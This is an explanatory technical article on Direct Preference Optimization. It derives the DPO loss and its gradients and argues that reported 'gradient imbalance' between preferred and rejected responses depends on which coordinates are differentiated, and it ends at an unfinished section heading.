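# Gradient imbalance between preferred and rejected responses in preference fine-tuning

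## How does a preference pair change a language model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgement, from a person or another model, about which response is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for learning directly from such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* that the rejected response gets the larger gradient, so that a model learns what to avoid faster than what to produce. How evenly DPO treats the two responses has been disputed since then.

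### Logits, tokens and very small probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last logit from 0 to 1 lowers the first token's probability to 0.58, even though that token's logit hasn't changed. Probabilities must add up to one, so when one token loses probability, the others together gain the same amount.

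The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a 50 per cent chance, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Excellent responses have tiny probabilities just as bad ones do, because there are so many ways to word an answer.

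For this reason practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The 200-token response has a log-probability of about −139. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) reports values such as −247 and −437; a log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability near $10^{-107}$. A fall of 10 units makes a response 22,000 times less likely, though it looks minor on a chart of such values.

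### Gradient steps

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short distance the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

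The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step, though practical optimisers also rescale the step. The probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that raises one probability will generally change the others too.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of this method. The trainer collects good responses and updates the model to raise their log-probabilities, using a loss that does not include bad responses.

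### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons call for a theory of how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assigns each response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

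Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, builds on this in stages. Trainers start from a supervised fine-tuned model and gather comparisons. They then fit a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, by minimising the following loss over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

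$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

After that the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy generating text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it involves several networks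 and constant sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the reward model and the sampling. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the same equation for the reward:

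$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The preference probability can then be written in terms of the policy itself, and the trainer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

### The DPO loss, part by part

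For one pair, write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the probabilities that the policy gives to the preferred and the rejected response, and $P_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $P_l^{\text{ref}}$ for those that the reference model gives them. The margin is

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{P_w}{P_w^{\text{ref}}} - \log \frac{P_l}{P_l^{\text{ref}}} \right]$$

Each logarithm inside the bracket is a response's gain: how much its log-probability has risen over the reference model. Multiplied by $\beta$, the gain is the response's implicit reward. The DPO loss for the pair is then

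$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The gradient takes two steps of the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$ with respect to the parameters. The result is

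$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to this, along $g_w$ and away from $g_l$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, the pair weight, is a single number that multiplies both parameter gradients.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair weight, which multiplies that pair's gradient, is exactly 0.5. At a margin of 2 the weight is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its initial value. A pair that the policy now ranks wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88.

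A margin of 2 represents a larger change in the model when $\beta$ is smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At 0.1, the two gains must differ by 20 units, so the ratio $P_w/P_l$ has grown by a factor of 485 million. At 0.5, they must differ by only 4 units, so the ratio has grown by a factor of 55.

The pair weight limits how hard training pushes the two responses apart, and Rafailov and colleagues thought it important. They trained a baseline that raises $\log P_w$ and lowers $\log P_l$ without the weight. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, this baseline can always reduce its loss by making the rejected response less likely. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. On the same task, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent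 of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's.

Developers took a few months to adopt DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that people didn't find the right data and settings until about autumn 2023. He says models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of work on DPO and its variants. Developers still used DPO in 2025 for models including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, though Lambert thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

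### Where the pairs come from

In the original paper's recipe, the trainer samples both responses from the reference model and asks people to compare them. In practice, many trainers reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and responses from any other source are called off-policy data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) covers both kinds in its analysis of DPO.

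The distinction between on-policy and off-policy pairs is a matter of degree. Pairs sampled from the policy just before training starts are on-policy at the first step, but become slightly less so with each update because the policy changes. Iterative versions of DPO address this by sampling and labelling new pairs between rounds.

Off-policy pairs also complicate the choice of reference model. When no suitable supervised model existed, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the dataset, so that the reference model would assign high probability to at least those responses. Many later trainers copied this step, which affects the training curves.

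### One loss, many models

For a single pair, the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two gains and on nothing else. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and three invented models that have all reached a margin of 2:

| Change in log P_w | Change in log P_l | Margin | Loss | Preferred response compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 485 million times likelier |
| +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.13 | 22,000 times likelier |
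| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.13 | 150 times less likely |

The three models have the same loss, but they may generate very different text. In the last row, both responses have lost probability, so other responses, which do not appear in the loss, must have gained it.

Which of these models a trainer ends up with depends on the optimisation trajectory, the sequence of parameter settings that a run passes through. The trajectory depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the other pairs in the dataset. The stopping time also matters, because $-\log\sigma(m)$ approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a DPO run on pairs that the model can order correctly has no natural end.

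Sasaki and Sato give an explicit formula for the trajectory in a simplified setting, where they treat the margins as linear functions of the parameters near the starting point. The total displacement of the parameters after training for a time $T$ is then

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

where $\Phi_i$ is $\beta(g_w - g_l)$ for pair $i$ at the starting point, and $A_i$ is the pair weight accumulated over time. Easy pairs soon reach a large margin and almost stop contributing, while hard ones keep pulling. Sasaki and Sato checked this on 1,000 preference pairs with the small language model GPT-2. The tenth of the pairs with the most accumulated weight held about 11 per cent of the total early on and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes through the data.

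They also show that if some change of parameters orders every pair correctly, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. So in the linear setting, training eventually converges to one direction, even though many directions would drive the loss to zero. This result describes the limit of very long training with fixed $g_w$ and $g_l$. In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters move, and training rarely makes 1,000 passes through the data.

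*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction between the endpoint and trajectory of training to criticise an earlier comparison of DPO with PPO. That comparison described the policies that minimise each loss but did not explain how training reaches an unwanted policy.

### What the training curves showed

Practitioners who plotted the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training often saw both fall. Tokens that appeared in none of the pairs tended to become more likely. Yan and colleagues trace the observation to training logs that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, put online in 2023. It differs from the original DPO paper's description of the update, which increases the likelihood of the preferred response and decreases that of the rejected one.

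Reports accumulated over the following year, and by April 2024 Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) described the falling likelihood of preferred responses as "well observed" in *From r to Q*. The team, which included two of DPO's inventors, reproduced the effect with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summarisation data. When they ran supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped it, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero, so the double fall, though common, was not a fixed property of the loss.

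In October 2024, Razin and colleagues listed six papers from that year that reported drops in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, and offered several competing explanations. They named the phenomenon likelihood displacement, and defined it as occurring when training lowers the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred responses lower than at the start. The effect still appears in ordinary training. Lambert teaches it with a DPO run of the one-billion-parameter Olmo model, in which the log-probability of the preferred responses can drift down even as the margin widens.

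## In what sense are the two gradients unequal?

Whether the two gradients are unequal depends on whether the DPO loss is differentiated with respect to the responses' log-probabilities, their probabilities, the logits or the model's parameters. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are exactly the same size, while those with respect to their probabilities usually differ. The papers that report a gradient imbalance use probabilities, or probabilities divided by the reference model's. They then infer that the response with the larger derivative changes faster, but this inference fails in a case simple enough to work out by hand.

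### Two derivatives of the same loss

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the margin contains $\log P_w$ with the coefficient $\beta$ and $\log P_l$ with the coefficient $-\beta$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log P_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log P_l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

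The derivatives of the loss with respect to $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$ are equal and opposite for every pair throughout training, whatever $\beta$ and the reference model are. So a small rise in $\log P_w$ lowers the loss by as much as an equal fall in $\log P_l$.

The derivative of $\log P$ with respect to $P$ is $1/P$, so one more use of the chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to the probabilities:

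$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{P_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l} = +\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{P_l}$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels $\beta$ and the pair weight:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial P_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial P_l}\right| = \frac{P_l}{P_w}$$

The less likely response always has the larger derivative, whichever of the two the judge preferred.

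In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the ratio with a pair for which $P_w = 0.10$ and $P_l = 0.02$. The derivatives are −10 and +50 in units of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so the rejected side's is five times larger in magnitude. They interpret this as a five times stronger optimisation signal on the rejected response. They also state that DPO is balanced with respect to log-probabilities, so the dispute is over what the ratio means for training, not over the algebra.

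The same derivation applies to any loss that depends on a pair only through $\log P_w - \log P_l$, so all such losses have the same ratio. Yan and colleagues find the same $1/P$ factors in IPO, a variant that steers the margin towards a fixed target. Supervised fine-tuning has such a factor too, since the derivative of $-\log P_w$ with respect to $P_w$ is $-1/P_w$. The ratio alone therefore can't explain why DPO would do worse than related losses that share it.

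### What the papers claim, and on what condition

Feng and colleagues differentiate with respect to $x_w = P_w/P_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $x_l = P_l/P_l^{\text{ref}}$, the factors by which the two probabilities have changed since training began. The ratio of the derivatives is then $x_l/x_w$. They claim that this ratio is below 1 for any preference pair, because training pushes $x_w$ above 1 and $x_l$ below 1.

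The two derivatives are the same size at the first step, since $x_w$ and $x_l$ both equal 1, so the claim is false there. Later in training, it holds under a weaker condition than Feng and colleagues assume. The margin is $m = \beta\log(x_w/x_l)$, so the ratio $x_l/x_w$ equals $e^{-m/\beta}$ and is below 1 exactly when the margin is positive. The preferred response can even have become less likely, as long as its probability has fallen by a smaller proportion than that of the rejected response. The inequality reverses for a pair with a negative margin.

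Yan and colleagues differentiate with respect to $P_w$ and $P_l$ themselves and derive three corollaries. The first is the ratio above, from which they conclude that the gradient on the rejected response grows faster as $P_w$ rises and $P_l$ falls. The second is that, if $\beta < 1$, the derivative with respect to $P_l$ goes to infinity and the one with respect to $P_w$ goes to zero as $P_l \to 0$. The third is that the probability of the preferred response will then tend to fall along with that of the rejected one, because the two share many tokens and patterns, and that unseen responses will gain the lost probability. The third corollary is a verbal argument and doesn't follow from the derivatives alone, which contain no term for shared tokens.

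A formal definition of balance comes from Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They call a preference loss balanced if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_w} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l}\right] = 0$$

and negatively imbalanced if the derivative on the rejected side is the larger one. That DPO is negatively imbalanced they present as an immediate corollary. For a single pair, though, the sum in the brackets is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1/P_l - 1/P_w)$, which is positive only if $P_w$ exceeds $P_l$.

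The average over a dataset is in effect the value for the single least likely response in the data. A response with a log-probability of −247 contributes a term of about $10^{107}$, while one with a log-probability of −437 contributes about $10^{190}$. If the least likely response happens to be a preferred one, DPO is positively imbalanced on that dataset under this definition.

### When the rejected response is the likelier one

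A model trained on preferences may still give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four public models, two of them trained with DPO. On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with rated answers, the preferred response's probability $P_w$ exceeded the rejected response's probability $P_l$ for only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs. For the rest, the derivative with respect to probability was larger for the preferred response.

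Length accounts for part of this, since preferred responses are usually longer. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, the share rose to 53 or 54 per cent, which is still close to chance.

When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, training seldom reverses the order. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, fewer than a tenth of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly were in the right order when the validation loss was lowest. This is because the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one only when the margin exceeds $\beta c$, where $c = \log(P_l^{\text{ref}}/P_w^{\text{ref}})$ is the rejected response's initial lead in log-probability. A moderate difference in length can produce a lead of 100, which requires a margin of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss for that pair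 must then fall from 0.69 to 0.000045.

Off-policy data have the same effect. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English language model, on mathematics problems, using the dataset's solutions as preferred responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones. Before training, the average log-probability per token was −1.43 for the solutions and −0.35 for the model's answers. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the rejected one is about $10^{47}$ times as likely as the preferred one. After DPO the averages were −1.27 and −0.43, which still gives a factor of about $10^{37}$. Pairing correct solutions with a model's own mistakes is common in practice, and it violates the condition $P_w > P_l$ by many orders of magnitude.

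The two versions of the claim can contradict each other about the same pair at the same point in training. Suppose the reference model gives a long preferred response a log-probability of −300 and a short rejected response −200, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ moves them to −295 and −215, which gives a margin of 2. In Feng and colleagues' coordinates, the derivative on the rejected side is 485 million times larger. With respect to plain probabilities, the derivative on the preferred side is about $10^{35}$ times larger. The next training step is the same in both descriptions.

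### Does the larger derivative mean the faster change?

Feng and colleagues conclude from their ratio that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the preferred one. *AdaDPO* likewise treats the ratio as a measure of how fast $P_w$ and $P_l$ change during training.

But a derivative with respect to $P_l$ measures how much the loss would rise per unit of $P_l$. It doesn't determine how far a training step moves $P_l$, because the step changes parameters, and the probability responds to them with a sensitivity of its own. That sensitivity, the gradient of $P_l$ with respect to the parameters, is $P_l\, g_l$. The rejected response's contribution to the gradient of the loss is therefore

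$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l}\,\nabla_\theta P_l = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{P_l}\cdot P_l\, g_l = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\, g_l$$

The large factor $1/P_l$ cancels with the small factor $P_l$. The same happens on the preferred side, so neither $1/P_w$ nor $1/P_l$ appears in DPO's gradient with respect to the parameters.

The pair with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 makes a convenient test. Take the simplest possible model, which has one adjustable logit $s_i$ for every complete response and a single softmax over all of them. The softmax's denominator cancels in $\log P_w - \log P_l$, leaving $s_w - s_l$. A gradient step therefore raises $s_w$ by some amount $\delta = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, lowers $s_l$ by the same $\delta$, and leaves all other logits where they are. To turn this into changes of probability one needs the derivative of the softmax, which is $\partial P_i/\partial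 s_i = P_i(1-P_i)$ for a response's own logit and $\partial P_i/\partial s_j = -P_iP_j$ for another's. For a small step,

$$\Delta P_w \approx P_w(1 - P_w + P_l)\,\delta = 0.10 \times 0.92\,\delta = +0.092\,\delta$$

$$\Delta P_l \approx -P_l(1 + P_w - P_l)\,\delta = -0.02 \times 1.08\,\delta \approx -0.022\,\delta$$

The preferred response gains probability more than four times as fast as the rejected one loses it, although the derivative for the rejected response is five times larger. The rest of the preferred response's gain, 0.070δ, comes from the other responses, which together hold 0.88 of the probability. With a step of $\delta = 0.1$, $P_w$ rises from 0.100 to 0.110 and $P_l$ falls from 0.020 to 0.018.

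Ma and colleagues prove the same thing. Their analysis also assumes one softmax over whole responses. It further assumes that the gradients of all the logits with respect to the parameters have about the same length $g$, and that they are nearly orthogonal, so that a push on one logit barely moves the others. They set $\beta = 1$. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 says that a DPO step changes the two logits by

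$$\Delta s_w = +\eta g^2\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta s_l = -\eta g^2\,\sigma(-m)$$

which is the symmetric push of the example. Theorem 2 then gives the change in each response's probability over a pass through the data:

$$\Delta P_i = \gamma P_i\Big(w_i - \sum_j w_j P_j\Big), \qquad \gamma = \eta g^2$$

where $w_i$ adds up the weights of the pairs in which response $i$ was preferred and subtracts those of the pairs in which it was rejected. For a single pair, $w_w = \sigma(-m)$, $w_l = -\sigma(-m)$ and every other $w_j$ is zero. Writing $\delta$ for $\gamma\,\sigma(-m)$, one recovers +0.092δ and −0.022δ exactly as before. The factor $P_i$ in front means that likelier responses change more, so the theorem contradicts the paper's introduction, in which DPO updates the model disproportionately on losing responses.

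What the two theorems do establish is a difference between DPO and a loss that meets the definition of balance. If the derivatives with respect to $P_w$ and $P_l$ are equal and opposite, the push on each logit acquires an extra factor of that response's own probability:

$$\Delta s_w \propto P_w(1 - P_w + P_l), \qquad \Delta s_l \propto -P_l(1 + P_w - P_l)$$

Theorem 1 as printed omits the leading factors $P_w$ and $P_l$, but the proof in the appendix and Theorem 2 include them, and direct differentiation confirms them. In the example, a balanced loss pushes the preferred logit about four times as hard as the rejected one. If the remaining 0.88 of the probability is spread over very many unlikely responses, $P_w$ rises about 14 times as much as $P_l$ falls. Balance in this sense makes the changes in probability less even than under DPO.

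The effect of balancing also depends on which response is more probable. If the two probabilities are exchanged, so that $P_w = 0.02$ and $P_l = 0.10$, the balanced loss pushes the rejected logit four times as hard as the preferred one. For most pairs in the AlpacaFarm measurements, balancing in probability would therefore strengthen the push against the rejected response relative to the push for the preferred one. Practical methods such as Balanced-DPO and AdaDPO use moderated versions of the correction.

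### Choosing the coordinates

The argument from derivatives to speeds would be sound if an optimiser adjusted $P_w$ and $P_l$ directly. Steepest descent has no meaning until one has decided how to measure distance, as *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains, and an ordinary gradient step measures distance in whatever coordinates it happens to use. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the same point about neural networks: plain gradient descent follows a different path after a change of variables, unless one converts the measure of distance along with the variables. The example shows how much depends on this. Each row applies one gradient step to the same pair and the same loss, with $\epsilon = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$:

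| What the step adjusts directly | Change in P_w | Change in P_l | Faster to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two probabilities | +10ε | −50ε | Rejected, 5 to 1 |
| The two log-probabilities | +0.10ε | −0.02ε | Preferred, 5 to 1 |
| The logits of one softmax | +0.092ε | −0.022ε | Preferred, 4 to 1 |

No language model works as in the first row. The third row is closer, because a network does produce logits, but it produces them for tokens rather than for whole responses, and all of them depend on shared parameters. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the one-step changes without assuming a softmax over responses. To first order in the learning rate,

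$$\Delta P_w = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,P_w\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta P_l = -\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,P_l\left(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

The factors $P_w$ and $P_l$ appear here too, so the ratio of the two speeds contains $P_w/P_l$, the inverse of the ratio of the derivatives. Unlike the toy calculation, the brackets also account for $g_w$ and $g_l$, which can differ in length and overlap in a real network. Jian and colleagues tracked both changes in a DPO run with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The probability of the preferred response changed more than that of the rejected one throughout, and the gap between the two changes widened. The larger change was not always an improvement, because both probabilities were falling late in the run.

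The critics' claim holds up better when change is measured in log-probability. In the softmax example, $\log P_w$ rises by 0.92δ while $\log P_l$ falls by 1.08δ, so the rejected response changes slightly faster in proportional terms. This happens because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a response that already holds much of the total has little room to grow. At $P_w = 0.9$ and $P_l = 0.02$, the proportional changes are +0.12δ and −1.88δ, a ratio of nearly 16. Single tokens often have probabilities like these, as do responses in toy models with ten possible answers, but whole responses of any real length have probabilities so small that the two changes in this calculation are equal in size to dozens of decimal places.

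Yan and colleagues' measurements on real models allow a rough check. They trained Baichuan2 models of two sizes on four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses, and reported the average log-probability per token before and after training. In seven of the eight runs, this average changed more for the rejected responses than for the preferred ones. By this measure, training does favour changes on the rejected side, but not according to the ratio $P_l/P_w$. In the 13-billion-parameter run that paired dataset solutions with answers sampled from the 33-billion-parameter model, the rejected responses were much more likely per token, so the derivative should be larger on the preferred side unless the lengths differed greatly. Yet the preferred responses' average rose by only 0.05, while the rejected responses' average fell by 0.31. The explanation must lie in the parameter gradients $g_w$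 and $g_l$, which the derivative with respect to $P$ leaves out.

### As the rejected response vanishes

The infinite limit in Yan and colleagues' second corollary does not by itself mean that updates keep growing, because the derivative is taken with respect to $P_l$ rather than $\log P_l$. As $P_l$ shrinks, the margin grows and the pair weight falls roughly in proportion to $P_l^{\,\beta}$. The derivative with respect to $P_l$ divides this weight by $P_l$, so it is proportional to $P_l^{\,\beta-1}$ and goes to infinity for any $\beta$ below 1, which includes every setting in common use. The derivative with respect to $\log P_l$ does not involve this division, so it is proportional to $P_l^{\,\beta}$ and goes to zero.

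The following figures hold $P_w$ at 0.10 and assume $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities. They give the size of each derivative:

| P_l | With respect to P_w | With respect to P_l | With respect to either log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 0.046 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.091 | 9 × 10⁸ | 0.0091 |
| 10⁻³¹ | 0.0010 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 0.00010 |

Between the first row and the last, the derivative with respect to $P_l$ grows by 26 orders of magnitude, while the factor that multiplies both parameter gradients shrinks to about a five-hundredth of its size. Yan and colleagues are right that the push on the preferred response weakens as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. But the push against the rejected response weakens at the same rate, so the whole pair has less effect on training, with no shift in emphasis from one response to the other.

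They also plotted the derivatives with respect to probability during a run on mathematics problems with on-policy pairs. The derivative for rejected responses rose steeply, while the derivative for preferred responses hardly changed. Under the formula, the rejected derivative must rise whenever $P_l$ falls faster than the pair weight, so the plot confirms the algebra but does not show that the updates became unstable.

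An appendix to the same paper comes close to conceding this. There Yan and colleagues carry the derivative through to the logits of individual tokens. Suppose that a response contains a token to which the model gave probability $p$. The derivative with respect to that token's logit then has the size

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1-p)$$

on either side of the pair, with opposite signs. Yan and colleagues conclude that the token-level gradients are of the same scale, and that DPO may not cause numerical instability in the generation of a single token. They maintain that the problems return once one considers how token choices compound over a whole response, but they don't derive this.

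The remaining inequality at the level of tokens comes from the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a derivative of size 0.1 times the common factor, and a token with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8 times that factor. The response made of less probable tokens therefore gets the larger derivatives, and with off-policy solutions that is typically the preferred one. In the 33-billion-parameter run with dataset solutions, the averages before training correspond to a typical token probability of 0.24 in the preferred responses and 0.70 in the rejected ones.

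### The comparison with reward models

Both Yan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues contrast DPO with the reward model of ordinary RLHF, which they describe as balanced. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two responses, the derivatives of its loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_R}{\partial r_w} = -\sigma(r_l - r_w), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_R}{\partial r_l} = +\sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

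The reward model's derivatives are equal and opposite, but they are taken with respect to rewards, while the DPO derivatives they are compared with are taken with respect to probabilities. DPO also has implicit rewards, and the margin $m$ is the difference between two of them. DPO's derivatives with respect to these rewards are $-\sigma(-m)$ and $+\sigma(-m)$, the same expressions as the reward model's.

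It is just as easy to make a reward model look imbalanced, though nobody considers this a defect of reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula contains $e^{r}$, the strength of a response, and the ratio of its derivatives with respect to the two strengths is $e^{r_l}/e^{r_w}$. As the reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, this ratio falls towards zero, as $x_l/x_w$ does in Feng and colleagues' analysis of DPO.

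A reward model's outputs can take any value, whereas DPO works with probabilities, which must add up to one, so only DPO can push probability towards responses that nobody rated. Yan and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose steadily during training, while the accuracy of a DPO model built on the same network and data fluctuated. The gradients with respect to the rewards can't explain this difference, because they are the same for both losses.

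Ma and colleagues extend the contrast to PPO's second stage, in which the policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty. The derivative of this objective with respect to a response's probability is

$$r - \beta\log\frac{P}{P^{\text{ref}}} - \beta$$

They call it positively imbalanced, because better responses have higher rewards and so larger derivatives. This label depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the rewards are 3 and 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy still equals the reference model. The derivatives are then 2.9 and 0.9. If we subtract 4 from the reward of every response, they become −1.1 and −3.1, so the rejected response now has the derivative that is larger in magnitude. The subtraction does not change which policy is best or the gradient with respect to the logits, because shifting every reward equally does not favor any response over another. The imbalance is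 therefore a poor explanation for a difference in performance, since shifting the reward scale can reverse it.

### Unequal weights between pairs

Differences in weight between pairs often go by similar names, but they are a different kind of inequality. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are 28 times as large for a pair with a margin of 0 as for a pair with a margin of 4. Within each pair, the preferred and rejected responses still get equal and opposite derivatives.

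In reward models, gradient size can differ greatly between pairs even under a loss that counts as balanced. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) studies reward models that consist of a language model with a linear scoring layer on top, and splits the size of a pair's gradient into two factors. The first is the prediction error, $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$, and the second depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. For the scoring layer, the gradient's length is exactly the error times that distance. The paper also derives an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network, assuming that the network responds smoothly.

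When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. Two programs that differ by a single faulty line have similar representations, so they produce a weak update even if the model ranks them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations and produce a strong update. Among the categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. The researchers then divided each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average, and reported gains of more than 5 per cent on the reasoning category.

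Chang, Sun and colleagues, in *GapPO*, instead weight each pair by the gap between the annotators' quality scores for the two responses. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 3.6, while a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9 gets 0.3, because they consider a small gap mostly annotator noise. They criticize existing methods for giving every pair the same gradient weight, which is true of DPO only at the first step, when every margin is zero. After that, DPO's weights differ with the model's margins rather than the annotators' scores.

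The two proposals can conflict, since near-identical responses may also have similar scores. Xie and colleagues would give such pairs more weight for carrying fine distinctions, while Chang and colleagues would give them less for being unreliable. Neither proposal changes how a pair's gradient is split between the preferred and rejected responses.

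## Why can the preferred response become less likely while the margin grows?

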